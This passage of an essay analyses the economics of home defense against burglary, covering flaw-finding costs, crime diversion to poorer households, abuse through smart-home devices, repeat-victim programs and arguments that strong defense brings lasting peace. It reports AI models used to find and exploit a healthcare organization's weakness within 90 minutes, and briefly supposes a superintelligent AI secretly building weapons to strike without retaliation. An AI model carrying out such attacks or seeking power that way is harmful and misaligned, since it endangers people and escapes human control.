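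Here *v* should be the extra profit the flaw makes possible, which may be much less than the value of the haul. In the earlier arithmetic, disabling a drone is worth only $150 to the thief, the difference between $250 from an ordinary house and his $100 alternative. A flaw that cost $500,000 would then pay for itself only if thieves used it on more than 3,300 homes.

A thief who breaks into 50 homes a year would need 20 years to reach the 1,000 homes, so the person who finds the flaw might sell the method, as sellers of keyless theft equipment do. With 25 buyers at $20,000 each, the finder recovers the $500,000 without entering any homes, and each buyer breaks even after 40 homes at $500 a home. But each sale makes the manufacturer more likely to learn of the flaw and fix it.

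A manufacturer can repair a flaw in every connected device with one update. Suppose burglars spend $500,000 finding a flaw, then use it in 50 homes a week and make $25,000 each week. They need 20 weeks to recover what they spent. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw after ten weeks, they lose $250,000. That risk discourages others from searching for new flaws, so fast repair deters attacks as well as stopping those already under way.

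Updates also carry risks. BLDGBLOG describes an update from the drone manufacturer DJI that stopped its Phantom drones from flying within 15.5 miles of central Washington. DJI did this for safety, but it shows that whoever controls the updates can switch off a whole class of devices in a chosen area. The blog gives the hypothetical example of a criminal group doing the same before a bank robbery. Devices may also never get another fix if their manufacturer goes out of business.

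Ekblom compares mass-produced locks to a field of identical potatoes, where blight spreads easily. He recommends that standards specify what a lock must withstand, such as 20 minutes of expert picking, and let manufacturers meet that requirement in different ways, so a burglar can't be sure what he will find at the next house.

Using a variety of defense products limits the damage from a flaw more than it discourages offenders from looking for one. If a million homes were divided equally among ten products, each product would still be in 100,000 homes, far more than the 1,000 needed to make finding a flaw profitable. But each flaw would expose only a tenth of the homes. A burglar who knew how to beat one product would also have to check ten houses on average to find one that used it. If each check cost him $5, his $250 gain would fall to $200 and he would still go ahead, but at $20 a check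 it would fall to $50 and he would give up.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

AI has made it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target and gave the AI very basic instructions. The AI found a weakness and exploited it within 90 minutes.

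The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that AI-driven attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, and its officials wrote that good security practice can prevent nearly everything they have seen. The attacks are also "noisy," so defenders can detect them fairly easily, but the agency warned that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

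Software makers had issued fixes at record rates for months before the rise. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet increased to match. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued then that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, at least for now. On 1 December, the agency called AI's latest results "a significant step up in cyber capability," after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

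The NCSC's warnings concern organizations, but the same economics apply to home equipment. Suppose AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw from $500,000 to $5,000. If burglars make $500 from each home, they recover that cost after ten homes. At 50 homes a week, that takes less than a day and a half, so the manufacturer would have to fix the flaw sooner than that to make the search unprofitable.

The manufacturer can also use AI to look for flaws. If it spends the same $5,000 before the product goes on sale, it may find the flaw first and protect every customer with one repair. AI also makes less difference to burglary than to online theft, because someone still has to carry the goods out of the house. The number of willing burglars therefore limits how many homes can be burgled in a week, though this limit doesn't apply to attackers who only want to watch people or demand money from them online.

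Households are less likely than companies to prevent even preventable hacks. A company can employ someone to install security updates and watch for suspicious activity. Few households do either, and some don't even lock their doors. A drone with automatic updates and mandatory two-step login would depend less on its owner for security. But owners can't fix a weakness in the manufacturer's servers, and an attacker who exploited one might reach every customer at once.

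### When adaptation cancels a gain

A new method does the most damage when it is cheap to copy and spreads faster than the repair. The Kia and Hyundai thefts met both conditions, since anyone could watch a video for free and more than two years passed between the start of the surge and the first upgrades. Keyless theft required expensive equipment and a buyer for the car. It slowed the long decline in British car theft and eventually reversed only part of it.

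Crime can rise after a successful defense for reasons other than adaptation. British credit card fraud fell after banks and retailers tightened checks and delivered new cards more securely, then began to climb again. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes the rise mainly to counterfeit cards and to fraud that doesn't require the physical card. Counterfeiting is a way around the checks, but fraud without the card grew as online shopping created a new opportunity for it.

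Burglars can also adapt to a drone without technical skill. Ekblom distinguishes measures that physically make a crime harder from those that make offenders afraid of getting caught, and tells designers to ask whether the threatened risk is believable. A strong door still takes time to break however many a burglar has seen, but a drone that only lights up and films a room may frighten him less each time if no police arrive and nobody recognizes his face. Regular arrests might restore that fear, but a software update can't.

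Drones that deter burglars only temporarily still have some value, but each burglary avoided costs more. The earlier estimate of nearly $37,000 per burglary avoided, for 1,000 homes with drones, was based on the drones working equally well for all five years. If the drones stopped deterring a third of the burglars they initially deterred after two years, the homes would avoid 12 burglaries instead of 15, at about $46,000 per burglary. If they stopped deterring all of them, the homes would avoid only six, at about $92,000 per burglary.

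## Which victims are left exposed

Even if burglars never learned to beat home-defense drones, many people would still be exposed. Some households can't afford a drone or can't make it work. Many crimes happen where it doesn't reach, such as on the street, at work and online. And some attackers live in the house or know its passwords.

### Households without protection

Ring's indoor drone needs Wi-Fi to navigate, which is an obstacle beyond its price because many poor households have no broadband. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults with household incomes below $30,000 had broadband at home, compared with 95% of those with at least $100,000. Frequent power cuts can also leave the drone uncharged.

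Renters often need a landlord's permission to change a lock or run a cable. The drone may suit them better than older equipment because it needs no drilling and they can take it when they move, but it can't strengthen a weak door.

A device that only sends video also depends on somebody responding to it. People who expect little from the police may not call them. In Buenos Aires, victims reported 74% of home robberies to the police in the early 1990s but only 43% in 2001.

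### Buenos Aires during a crime wave

Those reporting figures come from *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2006), a study of how a steep rise in crime affected rich and poor. Between the early 1990s and 2001, Argentina's unemployment rate rose from single digits to 18%, and recorded crime in the city of Buenos Aires more than tripled. In 2002 a polling company asked 500 households in and around the city which crimes they had suffered since 1990 and what protection they had. The economists divided the households into a richer and a poorer half by education, occupation and possessions.

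| Share of households | Richer half, 1990–94 | Richer half, 2001 | Poorer half, 1990–94 | Poorer half, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced entry to the home | 11% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Robbery outside the home | 12% | 38% | 8% | 31% |
| Private guards | 7% | 23% | 2% | 10% |
| Alarm | 10% | 25% | 2% | 8% |

The first period covers five years and the second only one, so the burglary figures need to be compared as yearly risks. If 11% of richer households had a burglary in five years, their yearly risk was about 2%, and it roughly quadrupled by 2001, although the unadjusted figure fell slightly. In the poorer half, yearly risk rose from about 1% to 12%. People may have forgotten some of the older burglaries, which would exaggerate both increases.

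Di Tella and colleagues compared each household with itself over time and found fewer burglaries in periods when it had guards or an alarm. An earlier burglary did not make a household more likely to buy protection later, so selection may be less of a problem here than in the English alarm figures. The police did not seem to favor the rich much. About 50% of the richer half and 44% of the poorer half said officers patrolled their street every day.

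The economists then estimated how much burglary had moved from richer homes to poorer ones. By their estimate, burglary would have risen by 4 percentage points if nobody had added protection. The extra guards and alarms should have cut that rise by 2.8 points for the richer half and 1.1 for the poorer half, leaving the poorer half with a rise of 2.9 points. Burglary in the poorer half actually rose by 7 points. The economists suggest that the other 4.1 points came from burglars who had turned away from richer homes.

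That is more than diversion alone can explain. The two halves contain the same number of households, so if protection spared the richer half 2.8 points, diverted burglars could add at most 2.8 points to the poorer half. All these estimates are imprecise, and they treat a five-year period and a one-year period as comparable.

Ronconi (2010), in *Comment on "Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave"*, raised the simpler objection that three quarters of the richer homes still had no alarm in 2001, so a burglar who avoided a protected one had plenty of other rich homes to choose from. Ronconi suggested instead that the economic crisis and the spread of *paco*, a cheap smokable cocaine residue, may have produced new burglars who robbed their neighbors, most of whom were poor. The survey collected no data on offenders, so it can't show whether this happened.

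A similar shift happened in the United States. Di Tella and colleagues cite work by Steven Levitt, who found that richer households were slightly more likely than poorer ones to be burgled in the 1970s. By the 1990s, poorer households were 60% more likely to be victims of property crime. Better security in richer homes could have caused this, but so could richer families moving to the suburbs.

The evidence that the poor suffered most of the increase in burglary is therefore stronger than the evidence that rich people's alarms caused it. Whatever caused the increase, poorer households had much less protection against it.

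### Can diversion do some good?

In *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* (2006), the law professor Robert Mikos argued that moving a burglary from one home to another can benefit society. Some people, whom Mikos calls "eggshell" victims, suffer far more than others from the same crime. They may lose a dead parent's ring, have more trouble replacing what the burglar took, or be too frightened to sleep. They have more reason to buy protection, so burglars who avoid protected homes will tend to burgle homes where they do less harm.

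In his example, a community of 100 households has ten burglaries a year. Ninety households would each lose $10,000 in a burglary, and ten would each lose $30,000, although the burglar gains no more from them. An alarm costs $1,500 and completely protects its owner. The alarm is worth buying for the ten, who expect to lose $3,000 a year without it. The other 90 expect to lose $1,000, or $1,111 once the burglars concentrate on them, so they don't buy one.

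There are still ten burglaries, but the total harm falls from $120,000 to $100,000. The alarms cost $15,000 in total, which leaves the community $5,000 better off. The diversion share is 1, so a count of crimes would show no benefit.

The argument depends on willingness to pay being a good measure of harm. If the ten vulnerable households can't afford $1,500, nobody buys an alarm and the community gains nothing. The result is worse if wealthier households buy alarms instead. Suppose ten wealthy households would lose $16,000 each, 80 others would lose $10,000 each, and the ten vulnerable households, which can't afford alarms, would each suffer $30,000 of harm. The wealthy households each expect to lose $1,600 a year, so they buy alarms for $1,500 each. The alarms cost $15,000 in total but reduce total harm only from $126,000 to about $122,000. The expected harm to each vulnerable household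 rises from $3,000 to $3,333.

Mikos expected such cases to be uncommon. Poor homes contain less to steal, so a burglar who avoids one wealthy house will probably choose another. Burglars who do turn to poor homes won't necessarily pick the most vulnerable people. Door locks are cheap, and some precautions require time rather than money. He cited a survey in Washington, D.C., that found wealthier residents were more likely to add locks and poorer ones more likely to stay home at night.

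His first reply is consistent with Ronconi's point about the unprotected rich homes of Buenos Aires, but burglary rose faster in the poorer half of that city. The Washington survey doesn't support his argument much either. Staying home every night may prevent a burglary, but it is a big sacrifice for someone who would rather be out or who works nights. An alarm bought to protect a ring of purely sentimental value might attract a burglar who takes the alarm as a sign of wealth.

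Mikos makes a good case that diverting crime isn't always a complete waste. His argument is weakest where the people who would suffer most have the least money, and he leaves open whether it is fair to push a crime onto a neighbor.

### Crime away from home

In 2001, 35% of the Buenos Aires households had a member robbed outside the home, while 10% had a burglary. Of the 173 households that said where the robbery happened, 125 named the street, 27 a car or public transportation, 15 a shop or restaurant, and three a workplace.

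Wealth gave little protection against robbery outside the home, which rose about as much in the richer half as in the poorer half. By 2001, about 60% of each group avoided dark places, and 47% of the richer group and 37% of the poorer group avoided wearing jewelry. Di Tella and colleagues found no link between these habits and a lower risk of robbery.

Richer households had added more protection at home, but their members did not suffer a noticeably larger increase in street robbery than members of poorer households. This mildly eases the worry that burglars will wait for owners outside. Burglars may still have switched to street robbery, because they could rob anyone who walked past.

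People who spend much of their time away from home gain least from protecting it. A taxi driver or a night-shift worker may be robbed at work even if their house is well defended. Home defense also does nothing to prevent online fraud.

### People the system lets in

A home defense system has to accept some people as belonging in the home, and those people commit much of the worst violence. *Femicides in 2024* (United Nations, 2025) estimates that partners or other family members committed about 60% of killings of women and girls worldwide, compared with 11% of killings of men and boys.

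Even violence during a burglary often comes from someone the victim knows. *Victimization During Household Burglary* (Catalano, 2010), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report based on survey data from 2003 to 2007, found that a household member suffered violence in about 7% of burglaries. The victim knew the offender in 65% of those cases, and the offender was a stranger in 28%. The survey counts as burglars only people who had no right to be in the home, such as a former partner, so these figures leave out attackers who live there.

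A camera that recognizes faces won't raise an alarm when an abusive husband comes home. It may also give him another way to control his wife. *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (Bowles, 2018), a New York Times article, is based on more than 30 interviews with abuse victims, lawyers, shelter workers and others. They described abusers who used phone apps to watch and listen to their partners or to operate household equipment remotely. One woman said the code to her front-door lock changed every day and she couldn't work out why.

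The abusers rarely need to be skilled hackers. In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) spoke with 89 survivors of partner abuse and professionals who help them. Many abusers owned the device or the account, knew the password, or forced their partner to reveal it. A stronger password does not protect a victim whose abuser chose it. The study dealt mostly with phones and online accounts. Together with the newspaper interviews, it shows how abuse through home equipment works, but not how common it is.

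A partner who moves out but keeps the account for Ring's drone might still be able to look around the home. An armed device would be far more dangerous, because an abuser who controlled an app like the one planned for the PaintCam could remove his partner from the list of welcome faces.

Ring's staff may also have access to customers' footage. In its 2023 case against the company, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee had watched thousands of videos of female customers, some in bedrooms and bathrooms.

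Home security can help once the attacker no longer has a right to enter. Grove, Farrell and colleagues (2012), in *Preventing Repeat Victimization*, found one suitable evaluation of such a program for victims of domestic violence. It combined personal safety plans, police patrols and monitored alarms, and calls to the police about domestic violence fell by about 8% relative to a comparison group. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single study and the change was small. Fewer calls could also mean that victims had become less willing to report. A drone would be useful here only if the person at risk could take over the account and shut out everyone else without the previous owner's consent.

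### Protecting recent victims first

If money for protection is limited, it makes sense to protect recent burglary victims first, because they are much more likely than other people to be burgled. Criminologists call this repeat victimization. One explanation is that some homes always look easy or rewarding, so different burglars choose them. Another is that the burglar learns the layout, the weak window and what he left behind, and he may wait for insurance to replace what he stole. Repeats tend to come soon after the first burglary, which suggests that the same burglars are returning.

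The best-known attempt to use this pattern took place on Kirkholt, a public housing estate of about 2,280 homes in Rochdale, in northern England. About a quarter of its homes were burgled in 1985. *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project* (Forrester, Frenz and colleagues, 1990) reports that a home burgled once was over four times as likely to be burgled again as an unburgled home was to be burgled for the first time. Nearly half of the homes burgled in December 1986 had already been burgled that year.

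The project began in early 1987. Workers visited victims and strengthened the doors and windows that burglars had used. Gas and electricity companies replaced coin-fed meters, since burglars had taken meter cash in 49% of break-ins. The half-dozen nearest households agreed to watch the victim's home and received better security themselves.

Burglary in Kirkholt fell to 40% of its earlier level within five months. The yearly total fell from 526 before the project to 223 in its first year and 132 in its third, a drop of 75% overall. In the rest of the police subdivision, burglary fell by 24% between 1986 and 1989, and there was no sign that Kirkholt's burglars had moved there.

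A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it's difficult to say which measure caused it. Removing the meters took away something to steal, so it could have reduced burglary even if the new locks did nothing. The project later added a credit union, work with schools and group sessions for offenders on probation. Repeat burglaries dropped to zero in the first five months, but first burglaries also fell so much that the evaluators could not show an extra effect on repeats.

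The project helped newcomers less than longer-term residents. People who had lived there for a year or less made up 21% of the victims interviewed in 1986 and almost 40% in the third year, although fewer people were moving to the estate. If those shares apply to all burglaries, the number fell by about half among newcomers and by about 80% among longer-term residents. Newcomers were no more careless about security. The project staff thought neighbors who didn't recognize newcomers couldn't tell them from burglars.

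Forrester and colleagues also argued for protecting victims even if every burglary moves elsewhere. Doing so would at least be "sharing the agony around," since ten households with one burglary each may be better off than one household with ten. This is a stronger reason to accept diversion than Mikos's, because it doesn't depend on who can pay.

Later projects had more modest results. Grove and colleagues pooled 19 evaluations of home burglary projects and found that burglary fell by about 17% relative to comparison groups. Across all the crimes they reviewed, 19 of 27 programs seemed to reduce crime, but only four of the 27 results were statistically significant on their own. Programs that installed locks did better than those that only gave advice, and the effect grew with the share of eligible homes that received the equipment. According to the College of Policing's *Measures to reduce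 repeat victimisation*, none of the home burglary studies assigned protection at random.

*Locks, lights, and lines of sight* (Curtis-Ham, Cantal and Gravitas Research, 2023) reports a randomized trial in New Zealand that divided 2,614 burgled homes by the last digit of the police case number. The program offered one group free door locks, window stays, security lights and trimming of bushes that hid the house. In the first year, the program did not reduce repeat burglary, though victims who received the equipment felt safer.

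The delay in installing equipment may have been part of the problem. The planners' figures imply that about 9% of burgled homes would normally be burgled again within a year, with roughly a quarter of these repeat burglaries in the first week, but half of the installations took 19 days or more. Many victims in the control group also bought their own equipment. In a survey, 40% of the control group said they had installed new lights, compared with 17% of those in the program.

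An indoor drone could arrive sooner because it needs no locksmith, and a victim could return it after a year for someone else to use. At about $110 each for the year, lending drones to 1,000 recent victims would cost $110,000. If the drones arrived after the first week, New Zealand's figures suggest that about 67 of those homes would otherwise be burgled again. If the drones halved that number, each burglary avoided would cost about $3,300, compared with the earlier estimate of nearly $37,000 for ordinary American homes. But halving looks generous, since free locks and lights had no measurable effect.

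Warning the neighbors costs even less. *Quantifying Crime Prevention Potential of Near-Repeat Burglary* describes a randomized trial in two cities where uniformed volunteers told nearby residents about a recent burglary. Neither city alone had a significant reduction in burglaries, but the two together had a slight one.

### Whom each kind of help reaches

Governments can extend protection by paying for it, requiring landlords to provide it, or including it in the standards for new homes, and each approach reaches different people.

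| Policy | Whom it reaches first | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A discount for any buyer | People who can pay the rest | The poorest, and renters who lack permission |
| Free equipment after a burglary | Victims who report the crime | Victims who don't report it, and homes not yet burgled |
| A duty on landlords | Renters, including those who would never ask | Poor homeowners and people with informal tenancies |
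| A standard for new homes | Whoever moves into a new building | Everyone in older homes |

Mikos distrusts subsidies and mandates because they stop people from weighing the full cost of protection against what they would lose. If the police mark property for free in one neighborhood, they may push burglars into another where people would suffer just as much. This objection applies most strongly to a general discount, since many buyers would face little risk. Limiting help to recent victims avoids much of the problem, because a burglary indicates high risk whatever the household's income.

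A program that relies on police reports would have missed more than half of the home robberies in Buenos Aires in 2001, and richer victims there were more likely to report than poorer ones. Victim support groups, clinics or landlords could also refer people to the program.

Renters can also miss out on free equipment if their landlord doesn't agree to it. In New Zealand, both the occupier and the owner had to agree to the work, and some homes dropped out because a tenancy was about to change. The national public housing agency removed the consent problem for its own tenants by approving all of its properties in advance. A legal duty to provide decent locks would do the same for private renters, though landlords might raise rents to recover the cost.

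Building standards require nothing of the resident, but they spread only as fast as new homes are built, as the Dutch rule did. A rule that also applied whenever an owner replaced a door or window, or rented a home to a new tenant, would reach older buildings sooner.

Locks are a better choice than cameras for all of these programs. They work without broadband, a subscription or a quick police response, and they don't record the people inside. A landlord who installed an indoor camera could watch the tenants, and in a shared home the most controlling resident might use it to watch the others. If a program supplies cameras or drones, the residents should control the accounts, and each adult should be able to ask privately for someone else's access to be cut off.

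## Whether strong defense makes a lasting peace

Giving better locks to renters and recent victims makes more homes hard to rob. Some writers hope that strong, cheap defenses will also bring a lasting peace without a powerful ruler to enforce it. They write about defensive technology and power in general, mostly with invasions, pandemics, hackers and AI in mind, so anyone who applies their argument to a house has to adapt it.

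### Mountains, castles and air filters

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the best-known version of the argument. In *d/acc* (2025), he wants inventors to concentrate on technology that makes defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks democratic and liberal societies do best where defense is easy. He expects people to fight where defense is hard, until the strongest rules the rest or someone poses as their protector and stays in charge permanently.

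Buterin's examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of lowland kingdoms. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he credited the mountains with protecting Switzerland during the Second World War, when Nazi-held territory surrounded it. He contrasted Switzerland with the Mongolian steppe, where he said people had to conquer or be conquered.

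Switzerland and Zomia are too few examples to establish a rule. Norway is mountainous too, and Germany occupied it in 1940. Switzerland also had a large conscript army, which is a collective defense, unlike one that each household buys for itself. Zomia's independence mostly ended in the 20th century, when governments got the roads and aircraft to reach the hills. Much earlier, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi helped cities resist invasion with better walls, until attackers developed better siege equipment.

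A castle was such a strong defense that a medieval lord could take what he liked from the peasants with little fear of revenge. Buterin says he does not want this kind of defense. Similarly, steel doors and cameras at the house where a burglary gang keeps stolen goods give the gang time to hide them when the police arrive. Defensive technology therefore reduces predation only if it helps victims more than it helps predators.

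Buterin also imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because buildings have good air filters and about 60% of people wear a mask or stay home when they test positive. Partial coverage is enough because each infection prevented also prevents the ones it would have caused. Home defense can work like this when an arrest stops a burglar who would have robbed 50 other homes. But a burglar, unlike a virus, can look for a house without a drone, so home defense may need nearly complete coverage.

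### Defenders that watch each other

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, starts from two dangers. Weapons may become so cheap that a few people could kill everyone. A world government strong enough to prevent that would be just as frightening, because bad people would compete to control it and nobody could stop whoever won.

The proposed answer is a network of "active shields," machines that detect an attack and respond to it. Different parties would own different parts of the network, and each part would monitor the others as well as the outside world. If one part attacked someone, the rest would combine to shut it down. The network could then work even though no single part was trustworthy.

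Watching for homemade weapons would require an extraordinary amount of surveillance. To limit what people learn from it, the sensors would encrypt their data and reveal it only after detecting an agreed sign of danger, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether a suitcase contains explosives. Foresight Institute also wants every machine that can kill to carry the equivalent of a police body camera, with the footage made public after a delay. It would accept a 20-year delay at first and try to negotiate a shorter one later.

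A street full of cameras is a weak version of this, since the doorbell across the road may record one owner's drone chasing a courier. A rule that armed home devices must keep footage of every shot would also help, because owners could otherwise delete it. But neighbors' devices don't check each other if one company runs them all. Foresight Institute also accepts that its shields may have to look inside homes, where people could make weapons. Many buyers of home security would see that as the kind of intrusion they wanted to prevent.

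The proposal's biggest problem is the period before everyone has a shield. A country that finished first could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before it finished. Foresight Institute admits that it has "no simple answer" to this, and that a shield could turn into a permanent military takeover. The problem is much smaller for households, because the first family on a street to buy a drone can't conquer its neighbors, and they can call the police if it attacks them.

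### The attacker's dilemma

After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it told her that it only had to be lucky once, while she would have to be lucky always. Security experts call this the defender's dilemma. In 2009, the computer-security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued that the reverse is true inside a computer network, where an intruder has to avoid detection at every step and the defender only needs to notice him once. Others now call this the attacker's dilemma and hope to create it by making attacks so likely to be noticed and punished that cooperating is the better option.

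If an intrusion takes ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the defender has a 65% chance of noticing at least one. The burglar in the earlier example, who had a 5% risk of arrest at an ordinary house, has a 92% chance of at least one arrest over 50 burglaries. But if defenders stop 95% of bombings, a group that needs only one success has a better than even chance of getting it within 14 attempts.

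Both dilemmas are real, and which one applies depends on how many times the attacker needs to succeed. Someone who lives by theft has to succeed repeatedly, which favors the defender, but someone who wants to kill a particular person or steal one fortune in cryptocurrency needs to succeed only once.

Any member of a large group can also inform on the rest, but robots could remove this weakness by doing the work of accomplices.

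A more fundamental objection is that the attacker's dilemma assumes the victim survives the attack and someone can then find and punish the attacker. These assumptions are safe for ordinary burglary, but they might fail for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. It might build weapons in secret, without human help, and strike only when nobody could hit back. The dilemma might then hold only if everyone agreed not to build such an AI.

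### When the first dollar of attack doesn't pay

Economists have worked out more exactly when defense ends predation. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and look for conditions in which nobody buys weapons at all. Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, gives a formula for the share of property that a defender keeps:

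*share kept = H / (H + θG)*

Here *H* is what the defender spends on defense, *G* is what the attacker spends on attack, and *θ* is how effective a dollar of attack is compared with a dollar of defense. If *θ* is 0.5, each dollar of attack offsets 50 cents of defense.

Let *K* be the value of the property an attacker could take. If nobody has attacked yet, the first dollar spent on attack gains the attacker about *θK/H*. Each further dollar gains less than the one before, so if the first isn't worth spending, none of them is. Attack stops paying when

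*H ≥ θK*

*The Social Benefit of War* (Hoffmann, 2007) derives this threshold from the same formula, adding terms for the cost of arms and for property destroyed in the attack.

A household with $20,000 of property has to spend $1,000 to deter attack if *θ* is 0.05, but $10,000 if *θ* is 0.5. The table shows what such a household would do if it wanted to have as much as possible left after theft and defense spending.

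| *θ* | Spending needed to deter attack | Household's best choice | Value stolen | What the household has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1,000 | Deter | $0 | $19,000 |
| 0.2 | $4,000 | Deter | $0 | $16,000 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | Deter | $0 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | $16,000 | Spend $6,250 and accept some theft | $7,500 | $6,250 |

Up to 0.5, the household does best by deterring attack completely. Above that, full deterrence costs more than it saves. In the third row, nobody steals anything, but the threat of theft still costs the household half its wealth, a loss that crime statistics would not show.

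Only the relative effectiveness of attack and defense matters in this formula. Suppose *θ* starts at 0.05 and new drone technology makes each dollar of defense twice as effective. The cost of deterrence falls from $1,000 to $500. If the same technology also makes each dollar of attack 20 times as effective, *θ* rises to 0.5 and the cost rises to $10,000, even though the household's equipment has improved.

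Hoffmann's term for destroyed property makes homes easier to protect, because less defense is enough to deter an attacker who gains only part of what the victim loses. If a burglar can sell goods worth $20,000 to their owner for a quarter of that, he is competing for $5,000. At a *θ* of 0.5, the household could deter him for $2,500. An army that captures a province can usually keep more of its value.

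None of these values of *θ* comes from data, and nobody has measured *θ* for burglary. It would differ between a steel door and a drone that only films. The model shows what has to be true for defense to end predation, but it can't predict whether a $250 drone is enough.

### What the model needs from defenders

In the version where defense ends predation, the defender spends first, the attacker sees the spending, and the defender can't reverse it. If both sides choose at the same time, as in Grossman's basic model, they always spend something on attack. Owners then keep 95% of their property when *θ* is 0.05 and only 67% when it is 0.5.

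Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, find the same problem when one attacker and one defender choose simultaneously. If arms cost both sides the same, the attacker would give up once the defender spent half its resources on them. But a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing, and attacking would become worthwhile again. The two sides therefore never reach a stable peace without arms. In some cases the defender spends more on the conflict than the attacker.

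Households therefore face an awkward choice between hidden and visible drones. Hidden drones may protect the neighbors too, but spending that a thief doesn't know about can't deter him. Visible drones deter him, but he can go next door, a possibility that a model with only one defender leaves out. Shavell's no-theft equilibrium depends on the assumption that thieves see every precaution perfectly.

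A fixed barrier meets the model's conditions better than a drone does. A burglar can see bars on a window, and the owner can't easily remove them. But an owner can switch off a drone or let its subscription lapse, as 40% of the Mexican car owners did with their trackers.

People may also choose not to deter predators even when they could. *Inequality, Predation and Welfare* (Grossman and Kim, 1996) models a society of well-off and poor people who can live by producing or by taking from producers. The less a poor person can earn honestly, the more guarding it takes to make honest work the better choice. The well-off guard this much when the poor are numerous and the gap between the two groups is not too wide. Otherwise, they spend less on guarding and tolerate some predation.

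*Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two families over generations, one of which may prey on the other. While the predators are poor, their victims tolerate them. As the predators grow richer on what they take, the victims' property eventually becomes so insecure that deterrence is worthwhile, though it still takes a lot of resources. These models leave out police, prisons and conscience, but they show why people may not buy enough defenses to end predation, even when defenses improve. They also suggest that raising what people can earn honestly, the *w* in the burglar's arithmetic, could make the same locks deter more burglaries.

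### Can the neighbors tell what a drone is for?

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which the things one state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Its neighbors arm in response, and countries that all want peace may end up at war. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming other states.

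A deadbolt is plainly defensive, since it can't hurt anyone outside the house. Ring's small, unarmed indoor drone is nearly as harmless. An outdoor patrol drone is harder to judge. If it can follow a prowler along a fence, it can also look through the neighbor's bedroom window, and if it's strong enough to carry a siren, it could carry a weapon. The neighbor can't tell by looking at it how its owner plans to use it, and a software update could change what it does overnight.

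Manufacturers could make the difference easier to see. A drone that physically can't leave the property, perhaps because it runs on a rail or a cable, is less threatening than one that is only programmed not to. Limits on weight and range would help too. But these restrictions would make the drone less useful against a burglar who runs away, so some owners would refuse them.

Neighbors have less reason than states to fear each other, because they share a police force and a legal system. Someone who dislikes the drone next door can complain to the city instead of buying a bigger one. This fear is more serious where people don't trust the authorities. Two rival gangs, or two villages in a dispute over land, could easily mistake each other's patrols for preparations to attack.

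*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small amount of arms is enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, their welfare falls at first, then rises beyond some point, though never back to where it was when defense was strong. The later rise contradicts most scholars' assumption that states do worse as attack gets easier.

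The simplified household model has a similar dip if the thief's gains are counted as well as the owner's losses. Combined spending on attack and defense is $1,000 when *θ* is 0.05 and $10,000 when it is 0.5. It peaks at $11,250 when *θ* is about 0.67, then falls back to $10,000 when *θ* reaches 1. The household, however, is worse off with every increase in *θ*.

Trager's result supports the hope that strong defense makes a lasting peace, but only if defense has a large advantage over attack. Where attack is very easy, a modest improvement in defense could leave both states worse off. The result also depends on each state being both a potential attacker and a defender, whereas most households never consider burgling anyone and so can't gain from easier attack.

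### Do cheap drones favor attackers?

An attacker chooses when and where to strike, so defenders have to be ready everywhere all the time. Cheap drones add to the attacker's advantage because many can be sent to one place. If 20 attack drones can overwhelm a house, each house on a street of 100 needs 20 interceptors to stop them, or 2,000 in total. Neighbors could share a smaller number, but only if the interceptors could reach any house in time.

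Drones also take the attacker out of danger. Foresight Institute points out that drone operators have no "skin in the game," and warns that robots can multiply violence by making it cheaper. An operator sitting ten miles away doesn't have to fear the homeowner's paintball gun or meeting somebody in the hallway. Buterin observed that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet although it had no real navy. Ukraine was defending itself, but it did so by attacking ships. Buterin concluded that military technology has unintended consequences and that its developers can't count on the right side to keep using it.

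Drones are less useful for burglary than for warfare. A drone can destroy a ship from a distance, but a burglar wants to take goods intact, and a small drone can't carry a television out of a house. Drones seem better suited to extortion, where a criminal can threaten from a distance to damage a home unless the owner pays. A household that had stopped every burglar could still be exposed to extortion.

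Whether strong defense makes a lasting peace depends on the technology and the crime. Locks and window bars help defenders and are hardly any use in an attack. Sensors mostly help defenders, although a burglar can use a hacked camera. Drones that can carry things are useful to both sides. Buterin's test is whether a tool works better for protecting than for destroying, and a free-flying outdoor drone may well fail it.

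### Attackers who don't want the loot

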